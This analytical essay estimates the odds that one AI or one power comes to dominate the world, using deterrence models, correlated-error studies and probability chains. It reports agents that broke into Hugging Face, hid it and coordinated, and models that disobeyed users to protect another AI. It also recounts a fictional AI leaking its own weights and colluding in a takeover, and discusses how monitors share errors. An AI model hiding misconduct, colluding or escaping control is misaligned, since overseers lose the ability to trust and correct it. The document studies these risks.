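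Some strategists think a partly successful strike could still be worthwhile. Under the "damage limitation" approach, which has long been American policy, losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. A leader would normally refuse to lose even two. But a leader who believed a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world might accept that loss, so fear of a rival's takeover could also weaken nuclear deterrence.

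Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming strike feasible, because the main obstacle has been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, defending costs ten times as much as attacking. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defending becomes cheaper than attacking. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its first strike, along with satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

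His own figures suggest this would be difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, production makes up 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only about two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper too, since much of their price pays for design and testing. That may be true, but his argument also requires the weaker country's costs to stay high. If that country's AI is only several months behind, it should soon be able to design cheap decoys and missiles of its own.

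Pimpale's point about casualties is more worrying. He expects very accurate missiles with small warheads to cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to perhaps tens of thousands. This would remove much of the moral objection that restrained American leaders in the 1940s.

The danger also depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt, which Winter-Levy calls the critical question. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all at once. A fast takeoff could give the leader a similar advantage more suddenly. Rivals would see a new network of satellites and have time to respond, but they might not notice that AI had become much better at analysing intelligence the leader already collected. Winter-Levy still expects armies and governments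 to take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than scientists take to make it.

An AI acting for itself might be harder to deter than a state. The threat of retaliation would give it a reason to hold back if it needed data centres, power stations and people to maintain them, but less of one once robots could do the maintenance. If the AI was secretly steering one side in a human conflict, its victims might not know whom to threaten. Nuclear weapons also would not stop a country from peacefully outgrowing all the others.

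### The calls for restraint in 2026

Between June and September 2026, the leaders of several rival AI companies came out in favour of slowing down. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic wrote on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company did not promise to pause alone, explaining that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion it thought was missing (Dawn). That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

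In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if this became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him.

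Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors also press the companies not to slow down. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the September statements.

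Katzke and Futerman think that states considering a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side most wants both to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. Suppose a state values both sides holding back at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should then hold back if it is more than 50% confident that the other side will. If the first two values were swapped, it should race however much it trusted the other side.

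The difference matters because inspections could be enough to solve a trust dilemma, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties for cheating. Whether the AI race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how likely the leader thinks it is to lose control of its own AI. Pimpale argues that a leading nation has no incentive to sign a treaty that would benefit only its weaker rival. But a leader that feared losing control of its own AI would benefit from the treaty too.

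The statements are encouraging but weak evidence that any of these companies would give up a decisive advantage. A company gives up much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, and a leader that wanted to dominate would also want its rivals to slow down.

### How to tell whether deterrence works

The absence of an attack proves little, because the leader may have been unwilling or unable to attack. But if the leader is an AI, researchers could repeatedly give it the same opportunity to break a rule while varying its chance of success and the penalty for failure. An AI that breaks the rule less often as the penalty rises is being deterred, and it might attack once it was confident of winning. An AI that obeys even when it believes nobody could stop or punish it is probably unwilling. However, a capable AI may recognise the experiment and change its behaviour. According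 to Martin, the agents that broke into Hugging Face concealed their misbehaviour, so the risk of discovery had apparently affected what they did.

A credible threat of sabotage would have worked as a deterrent if it led a state to abandon a dangerous project and no war followed. If the state instead moved the project to a secret site, the threat would have failed and made the next project harder to find.

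Nuclear powers that were losing confidence in their weapons would probably show it in their behaviour. Pimpale expects them to build more missiles, shorten the time leaders have to decide, and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before an enemy warhead has landed. These steps might restore deterrence for a while, but with more accidents. It would be a worse sign if each new launcher cost the defender more than the attacker spent to neutralise it, or if a navy could follow every enemy submarine for months without losing track of any. Governments would try hard to keep such an ability secret, so outsiders might learn of it too late.

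The companies' restraint is easier to check. The best evidence of it would be a leading company accepting outside inspection and then delaying a finished model while a competitor caught up.

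## Whether decentralised development prevents a singleton

A leader willing to take power still has to beat everyone who could stop it. More developers should make this harder, which is why decentralised development is the only one of Hendrycks's four factors that lowers the chance of an AI singleton. How much it helps depends heavily on how independent the developers are. If their AIs share weaknesses or goals, six developers may offer little more protection than two.

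### More rivals to defeat

The lag between the first and second AI should shrink as more projects join the race. Suppose every developer reaches a given level of capability at a random moment within the same two years. The average gap between the first and the second is then 24 ÷ (*n* + 1) months, where *n* is the number of developers. That is eight months with two developers, four months with five and two months with eleven. Only developers near the frontier have this effect. Adding a hundred companies two years behind the leader would not change the gap between the leader and its nearest rival.

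In the two-AI version of the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the lag and the rival's defence combined. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model to many AIs by requiring the leader to meet this condition against every rival *i*:

*AT*ᵢ < *LT*ᵢ + *DT*ᵢ

Suppose a leader has three rivals that each need one month to prepare a defence. The table counts time from the end of the leader's takeoff.

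| Rival's lag | Rival's defence ready after | Attack that takes 3 months | Attack that takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | Fails | Fails |
| 3 months | 4 months | Succeeds | Fails |
| 6 months | 7 months | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The three-month attack defeats two rivals, but the nearest one survives, so no singleton forms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect each attack to take longer when there are more rivals, because the leader has to divide its resources between them. In the example, an attack that took twice as long would leave two rivals undefeated. Having more rivals wouldn't slow the leader's attacks if a single method worked against all of them, since the leader would only have to develop it once.

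The same reasoning works with probabilities. If a leader has a 70% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Chance against each rival | One rival | Two rivals | Five rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Having many developers is a strong defence against a leader with a modest advantage, but the defence becomes very weak if the advantage is overwhelming. Hanson's and Christiano's arguments for gradual, widely shared progress therefore matter here too, because they are reasons to expect the leader's advantage to be modest.

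A low chance of winning also makes an attack less tempting. In the earlier example where a failed attack was only slightly worse than peace, an AI needed a chance of success above 20% to attack, so 17% would not be enough. An AI that did not know whether it was ahead would have even less reason to attack. If six AIs seemed equally likely to be the leader, and only the leader could win, each would estimate its own chance at about 3%.

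More rivals also mean more potential attackers. If each of five rivals had an independent 10% chance of attacking an AI, the chance of at least one attack would be 41%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this added risk would push AIs towards defence, but they assume that a completed defence works against everyone. If each attacker required a different defence, an AI with many rivals might decide that striking first was safer.

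### Shared weaknesses

The 17% figure depends on the assumption that the leader's attacks on the five rivals succeed or fail independently. If the rivals had exactly the same weaknesses, an attack that beat one would beat them all, and the leader's chance of beating all five would be 70%.

The truth is probably between the two. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five rivals share a flaw the leader can exploit, and that if they don't, the leader has an independent 40% chance of defeating each one. Its chance of defeating any single rival is still 70%, but its chance of defeating all five is about 51%. Even with a hundred rivals, that chance would not fall below 50%.

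Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Frontier AIs may therefore be more alike than AIs in general.

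Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, while independent errors would have produced less than one such question. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the models were worth with the formula

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

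where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

With the same correlation, five rivals would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and the leader in the example would have a 49% chance against two. This conversion is crude because the formula measures how much a vote gains from extra voters, which is not quite the same as how often everyone fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that the two can differ a lot. In areas such as open-ended mathematics and coding, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. On some multiple-choice tests, however, almost every question was answered correctly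 by at least one model.

Using AIs from different developers may do less to prevent a singleton than people expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports tests of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgements. A simple calculation shows why the effect is small. If a leader has a 70% chance of defeating each of two rivals, its chance of defeating both is 49% plus 21% times the correlation between the two outcomes. Reducing that correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance only from 57% to 54%.

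All this evidence concerns wrong answers. A developer's models could give the same wrong answers as its competitors' models without the developer being vulnerable to the same attack, because its security also depends on its staff, buildings and networks. But AIs will increasingly guard those networks, and many developers use the same chips and software, so it would be very optimistic to assume that their vulnerabilities are fully independent.

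Shared weaknesses could even make decentralisation backfire. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that more projects make it harder for humanity to avoid building power-seeking AIs, or to detect and disable them. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of building an AI that tries to take over, the chance of at least one attempt is 10% with one developer and 47% with six.

| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of a takeover |
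|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Six developers, independent weaknesses | 47% | 17% | 8% |
| Six developers, partly shared weaknesses | 47% | 51% | 24% |

These invented figures overstate the risk of a singleton when there are six developers. Only the leading AI is likely to have a 70% chance against each of the others, and several AIs that tried to take over at once would hinder each other. Still, adding developers does little to prevent a singleton if it increases the number of attempts as much as it reduces each attempt's chance of success.

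### Developers, users and goals

*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* counts hosting as a third kind of concentration, alongside development and control over what AIs do. A few developers might license their models to hundreds of other companies, which rent them to users. The essay argues that the AIs would then be unlikely to merge into a single agent with one goal, because so many people would be directing them.

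One reader objected that these forms of concentration depend on one another, since whoever owns the models and computers can cut everybody else off. The author replied that a host needs its customers' money. Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but doing so would ruin its business. Contracts and laws could give users further protection. This reply is convincing in normal times but much less so during a fast takeoff, when a company might manage without customers for the few months it needed. The author also accepted that a government could nationalise AI, which might mean the government had real control all along.

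The essay treats the AIs' own goals as part of control, but they need separate attention in assessing whether an AI might take over. A user who rents a model chooses its task, but that doesn't necessarily change any deeper goal the model acquired in training. Millions of copies could share that goal while doing completely different jobs.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario written around the start of 2026, describes an AI called Agent-4 whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Agent-4 leaks its own weights onto the internet, and more than a dozen governments run it in their own data centres, believing they can switch it off if it stops serving them. All the copies are working towards the same end, even though control over Agent-4 has become much more decentralised by the usual measures, and each government gives its copy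 more access to weapons and infrastructure.

### Similar AIs and coalitions

AIs could also end up with similar goals without being copies of one model. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will probably license or adapt an existing one. A rival that trains its own has good reason to follow a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers also use their current AIs to build the next ones, and any flaws may carry over. If these pressures are strong, nearly all advanced AIs might be safe, or nearly all might be dangerous, so it would be a poor strategy for an overseer to rely on using good AIs against bad ones.

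Similar methods don't guarantee similar goals, however. Companies train their models further on different data for different jobs, and nobody knows how far this changes what an AI is ultimately trying to do. Even AIs with the same kind of mind might not cooperate. Humans are very alike and still fight wars, and two identical AIs could fight if each wanted resources for itself. They would have much less to fight about if both wanted the same outcome for the world, such as having as many theorems proved as possible.

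AIs with different goals might still form a coalition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that two AIs would collude against humans whenever colluding served both their goals better. They might collude more easily than people do, because they could communicate very quickly and perhaps inspect each other's inner workings. A coalition could also be hard to spot in advance because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, groups of AIs can have abilities or goals that no single member has.

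Some early evidence shows that AIs can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. METR found that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, leading models from several developers sometimes disobeyed their users to protect another AI, although nobody had told them to. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be imitation of human loyalty, a general aversion to harming others, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

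Protecting another AI from being shut down is very different from joining it to rule the world. To conspire, AIs from competing companies would need to find a private way to communicate and trust one another to share the power they gained. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such bargains would hold, because the stronger AI would still gain by attacking its partner later. Coalitions between copies of the same AI seem considerably more likely than coalitions between AIs from competing companies.

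### How many powers could become one

Even if no AI wins at first, one might later. The leader could defeat its rivals one at a time and use each victim's computers against the next. If its chance of success rose from 70% against the first to 80%, 90%, 95% and 98% against the others, its chance of defeating all five would be about 47%, compared with 17% if it stayed at 70%. But the survivors would have more warning and a strong reason to unite.

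According to *Superintelligence*, a second technological leap could give one of several existing superintelligences a decisive advantage. So even if a balance of power survived the arrival of advanced AI, a later discovery of equal importance might end it.

A world with many powers can become a singleton in any year, but a singleton can prevent new rivals from emerging. A lasting balance of power therefore requires the yearly chance of a singleton forming to keep falling. If that chance stayed at 1%, the cumulative chance would reach 63% over a century. If it began at 1% and halved every decade as defences improved, the cumulative chance would be only about 18%.

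Rivals may also combine voluntarily or because a government forces them to. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, three American companies are a month apart at the beginning of 2027, a smaller gap than Epoch AI's scores suggest for the leading companies in May 2026. The two followers merge because they fear the leader. The US government then uses emergency powers to sell most of the leader's computing power to the merged company, because China has moved ahead. Within a year, a dominant American project has formed without anyone planning it.

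Agent-4 and the leading Chinese AI have become allies. They believe they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer a deal to the remaining American AI, which accepts. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms-control treaty and a secret agreement to divide up space. Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

Consensus-1 might count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though it came from a stalemate rather than from one AI defeating the rest. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, commented that the events felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but that similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. A scenario like this can show that a chain of events makes sense, but it is little evidence of how likely the whole chain is.

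### Dangerous technology and the demand for a central authority

The spread of AI could persuade people to accept a central authority. Suppose AI lets anyone who has it design a devastating virus, and each person or group with access has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one each year. The yearly risk of a release is 0.1% with 1,000 such people or groups, and 63% with a million. Few governments would tolerate the higher risk, and policing only their own citizens would not protect them from a virus released abroad.

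*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says that American and Chinese concerns about the most dangerous AI capabilities are converging. It adds that "shared anxiety is not a policy", because governments still have to agree on which systems need extra scrutiny.

An agreement would not have to create a singleton. Governments could set up an agency that inspected data centres while they kept their own armies and the right to leave. Such an agency could not defend its own supremacy, so it would fall well short of Bostrom's definition. It would come closer if members gave it the power to shut down any data centre in the world and the means to defeat a country that refused. They would probably give it less power if they had other good defences. Better vaccines and early detection of outbreaks, for instance, would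 reduce the need to watch everyone who might make a virus.

### Open weights or narrow control

Releasing the weights of a powerful model is the quickest way to spread access to it, but it also removes most of the developer's ability to prevent misuse. According to AI Safety Book, the companion website to Hendrycks's textbook, misuse by the public becomes more likely as more people have access, while misuse by officials and elites becomes more likely when a small group has tight control. Such a group could use AI to lock in its own values.

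A small group with sole access to the best AI could try to create a singleton directly, whereas misuse by the public would be more likely to create demand for a central authority, as in the virus example. If a few attacks were serious, the response might centralise power more than an open model had spread it.

Open weights also do less for decentralised development than they appear to. A thousand companies that run the same open model depend on its developer for the next version. They also share the model's flaws, which an attacker can study on their own computers. Open models help more when other developers learn from them and train different models, as Chinese companies have done.

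Developers can remain independent without publishing their weights. In late 2026 several companies competed at the frontier while selling access to closed models, so they could monitor users and withdraw dangerous features. For the most dangerous capabilities, this arrangement seems better than either a monopoly or open release, as long as outsiders can check what the companies do with their own models. Open release is easier to defend for weaker models, because many more people can look for faults and a company or government cannot easily take the model away.

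### Technologies that keep power spread

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people have neglected ways to make a world of many powers safe, partly because they assume a single power would be safer or is inevitable. The essay comes from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on technologies for this purpose. It does not claim that many powers are more likely than one, and calls its discussion of likelihood highly speculative.

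Its most practical proposal is to build computer systems from isolated parts, each with only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part gains very little. An existing example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers have proved mathematically that it enforces this isolation, and autonomous vehicles using it withstood attacks in a test by the American defence research agency DARPA. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, such systems would lengthen attack times and give followers a defence they could prepare before completing their own takeoff.

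Another hope in the essay is that AI will help people cooperate without a central authority. Personal AIs could look for mutually beneficial deals and negotiate the terms. If two parties used programs that could read each other's code, each party could check in advance that the other would keep its promise. This would address the lack of trust that makes bargains between rivals fragile, but only if each side could be sure the code it had read was the code actually running.

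Another proposal is to encrypt the AI and let several organisations train it in turn, each on its own data. The AI's owner would keep control of the model, and each organisation would keep control of its data. Smaller developers could then pool resources without merging. The essay acknowledges that the most relevant kind of encryption is not yet practical for large AI systems. It also recommends networks of specialised AIs in place of one general system. The market has mostly moved towards general systems instead, and the strongest models of 2026 are general-purpose.

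Secure software looks like the best of these ideas because it already exists and would be useful whoever was ahead. But it would also make the leading project harder for rivals to sabotage, which could weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

### How to tell whether rivals are independent

Measuring how independent developers are would take experiments, though counting them is easy. Security testers could try the same attacks on several companies' systems and compare the share that beat every system with the share expected if their weaknesses were independent. If each of five systems fell to 20% of attacks, independent weaknesses would mean that about 0.03% of attacks beat all five. If 10% did, the five systems would be much closer to being one target.

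Researchers could test the AIs' willingness to collude by having one propose a secret plan to another and seeing whether the second reports it. They should compare copies of the same model with models from different developers, and vary how much the second AI would gain from the plan. The most reassuring result would be that the second AI reports the plan even when it believes it is unobserved.

Agreement between two AIs monitoring the same system should count for less than it usually does, because they may share errors. Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it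 can prove that two monitors share errors but cannot rule this out.

A developer's independence also depends on its suppliers. If it rents its computers from a competitor, or trains its models mainly on a competitor's outputs, it could lose its place at the frontier as soon as the competitor cuts it off. Governments could ask each company how long it could keep training and defending its models if its largest supplier stopped cooperating. A company that could last only a few weeks would be a weak check on a leader who controlled that supplier.

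## How the factors combine into a probability

Published estimates of the chance of a singleton range from 0.3% to 75%. Much of that spread arises because hardly any two estimates cover the same outcomes over the same period.

### Published estimates

Bostrom's judgement that a singleton is more likely than not covers every route to one and has no deadline. In *My Answers to the Big Questions* (first published in 2021), the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis estimates the chance that one superintelligence will go unrivalled for long enough to become more powerful than any single government. This is a lower bar than a singleton, since such an AI might still lose to several governments together. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) contrasts a singleton with a multipolar world. *Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* (2026) estimates the probability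 of the opposite outcome, in which several superintelligences compete indefinitely.

Two other sources estimate the chance of lasting human tyranny: a 2008 Econlib post by the economist Bryan Caplan, and *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Tom Davidson's estimate, in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, covers only an AI-enabled coup, which could happen in one country and leave the rest of the world independent.

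| Source | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis | 75% | One superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government |
| Bostrom | Over 50% | Any kind of singleton eventually forms |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 33% | Transformative AI results in a singleton |
| *Fragmented Superintelligence* | 55–65% | Several superintelligences stay in competition |
| Davidson | 10% | An AI-enabled coup within 30 years |
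| Caplan | 5% | A world totalitarian government forms within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% | A totalitarian ruler uses new technology to stay in power indefinitely, over roughly the next century |

Some of these figures have changed a lot. The Metaculus forecast was 50% in October 2024, with a range of 17% to 74%, and had fallen to 33% by November 2025, although the number of forecasters had only grown from 54 to 59. Anthis raised his estimate from 65% to 75% between early 2023 and late 2024, saying that he expected human-level AI sooner. That seems like a weak reason, because an earlier arrival doesn't by itself make anyone's lead longer.

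80,000 Hours is unusual in showing its arithmetic. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed, which multiply to about 0.3%. The calculation leaves out AIs that take power for themselves and singletons that aren't totalitarian.

### What the 17% figure leaves out

The post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also derives its figures in steps. The first step covers what the leading AI project attempts, and the next covers whether that attempt ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or loses power.

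| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by one nation (unipolar) | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, about 17% |
| No nation dominates (multipolar) | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The probability of catastrophe is the remaining 7/12, or about 58%. Most of that is the 1/2 probability (2/3 × 3/4) that one nation attempts to take control and the attempt ends in catastrophe.

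According to a footnote, the catastrophe figure includes outcomes in which one or more AIs rule after humanity has lost power. So the 17% covers only singletons that a nation controls. The author thinks the most likely outcome is that AI takes over while nations are trying to beat each other.

The post doesn't estimate how many of the catastrophes would leave one AI in charge, although that number matters a lot.

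| Share of catastrophes that leave one AI in charge | Chance of an AI singleton | Chance of either kind of singleton |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17% |
| A quarter | 15% | 31% |
| Half | 29% | 46% |
| All | 58% | 75% |

Even part of the multipolar 25% might count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition. In one of the post's multipolar stories, the nuclear powers together build a single superintelligence that shapes the rest of history according to their wishes.

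The calculation also has no row for a failed bid that leaves several nations in power, though in another of the post's stories, rivals discover a secret project and force it to become a joint one. Including such cases would lower both the 17% and the 58%, unless the joint project itself became a singleton.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show how the steps combine and are not a forecast. The first column of figures is for someone who finds the case for a lone winner convincing, and the second is for someone who expects power to stay spread out. The actor could be an AI, a company, a government or a small group.

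| Step | Lone winner | Power stays spread |
|---|---|---|
| One actor gains an apparently decisive lead by 2100 | 70% | 10% |
| It tries to take control | 80% | 40% |
| It succeeds | 80% | 40% |
| Its control lasts at least a century | 80% | 50% |
| **Singleton by seizure** (the four steps multiplied) | 36% | 0.8% |
| Singleton by agreement | 5% | 5% |
| **Total** | 41% | 6% |

The lead only has to appear decisive, because an attempt backed by a truly decisive lead could hardly fail. The 5% is the chance that a singleton forms by agreement without anyone seizing power first, so the probabilities of the two routes can be added.

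People on each side could defend their inputs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's best guess is that some set of skills will let one AI leave the rest behind, as humans left other animals behind, though they admit that this may not happen (*Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). On the other side, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced AI might easily dominate rivals who had only today's AI, but not rivals whose AI was slightly worse than its own. Nuclear deterrence is a reason for low figures in the second and third steps.

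Replacing one input at a time with the other side's figure shows which disagreement matters most.

| Input replaced | New total for "lone winner" (was 41%) | New total for "power stays spread" (was 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining the lead | 10% | 11% |
| Trying | 23% | 7% |
| Succeeding | 23% | 7% |
| Lasting | 27% | 6% |

Gaining the lead affects the result most, but only because the two sides' estimates of it differ by a factor of seven. Someone who gave an attack on nuclear powers a 5% chance of success would differ from the lone-winner side by a factor of 16 on that step, which would then matter more than the lead. That is plausible, because in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples the first AI's chance of winning ranges from 0.3% to near certainty.

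Someone who doubts that anyone could seize the world should pay more attention to agreement, which supplies 5 of the 5.8 percentage points in the sceptical column. Raising the probability of agreement from 5% to 15% would bring that total to about 16%, a bigger change than any of the four replacements makes to it.

The final step also depends heavily on how long control has to last. If the risk of losing control is the same every year, an 80% chance of keeping it for a century means a yearly risk of about 0.2%, and a 50% chance means about 0.7%. Over a thousand years, the chances of keeping control fall to about 11% and 0.1%. The two sides' estimates for this step would then differ by a factor of roughly 100, far more than their estimates for the lead.

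Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) goes further than the sceptical column. It argues that minds and governments are unified only while they act against outside resistance, so a ruler with no rivals left would soon become divided. This is plausible for human institutions, which have always had factions, but it is less clear that the argument applies to copies of one AI that all want the same thing.

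In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever first held them could keep them indefinitely. The yearly risk to a singleton could therefore fall almost to zero if it survived long enough to settle other stars.

These totals include singletons controlled by people as well as by AIs. Suppose an AI acting for itself holds the lead in half the lone-winner cases and tries to take control in 95% of them, while people hold the lead in the other half and try in 65%. The average rate of attempts is still 80% and the chance of a seizure is still 36%, of which about 21 percentage points are AI singletons and 15 are human ones. In the sceptical column, the chance of an AI singleton would be at most 0.8%, unless governments agreed to put an AI in charge.

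### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the chance of a lead by the overall chance that an attack succeeds would be a mistake, because the conditions that produce a large lead also tend to help an attack succeed.

Takeoff speed is the clearest example of one factor affecting another, because a fast takeoff could turn close competition into a monopoly. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that runaway progress could give one developer a lasting advantage. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further and claims that once AI has mostly automated the bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. That is too strong if rivals can copy the leader or automate their own research soon afterwards, but if they can't, the leader's advantage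 does seem likely to grow.

Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. (MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three, though an intelligence explosion need not be that fast.) In a fast takeoff, let the chance of a decisive-looking lead be 70% and the chance that an attack succeeds be 90%. In a slow one, let them be 10% and 30%. The average chance of a lead is then 30% and the average chance of success is 50%, which multiply to 15%. But the chance of getting both is really

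1/3 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 23%

Most leads occur in fast takeoffs, where attacks usually succeed, so the correct figure for the third step is the chance of success *given* a lead, which is 77%, not 50%.

A visible lead can also lower the chance of a seizure, because it gives rivals a reason to sabotage the leader. In the lone-winner column, suppose half of all leads are visible enough to provoke sabotage, and that sabotage halves the chance of success from 80% to 40%. The average chance of success falls to 60%, and the chance of a seizure falls from 36% to 27%. A leader that expected sabotage might also attack sooner, which would raise the probability of an attempt.

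*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how two states would respond to the gap between them and to the risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, both race because each fears the other's first move more than it fears catastrophe. Under others, they face a trust dilemma. In other cases, the front-runner expects to win but pauses because it fears catastrophe. A bigger lead therefore doesn't always make the leader more likely to use it.

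Agreement and seizure also affect each other. Caplan lowers his 5% estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. These figures are consistent only if he thinks the chance of the number falling to one is at most 20%, since 20% × 25% is already 5%. That 20% maximum is far below Bostrom's figure for a singleton, although a singleton could also form while separate countries survived.

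Caplan worries that people will create a world government to deal with some exaggerated danger and that it will then turn totalitarian. In the worked example, this wouldn't change the total, because the world would have a singleton either way, but it would change who was in charge. A treaty could also help a later dictator who would have struggled to conquer the world from outside.

Long chains can also mislead by making almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his description, quoted in a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, people list many stages, multiply their probabilities to get a tiny number, and forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. The sceptical column has this problem to some extent, because it allows for only one attempt. If an independent opportunity with the same 0.8% chance came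 up once a decade for seven decades, the chance of at least one lasting seizure would be about 5.5%.

### How far to trust the inputs

Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI, even on much easier questions than these. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

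| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
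| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the one in the last row by December 2027. He was more bullish than most forecasters on the two tests, but his guesses were still far too low. His median revenue forecast may turn out too high.

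Forecasters have done much better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The one big miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median forecast was again too low, at 62% against an actual 82%.

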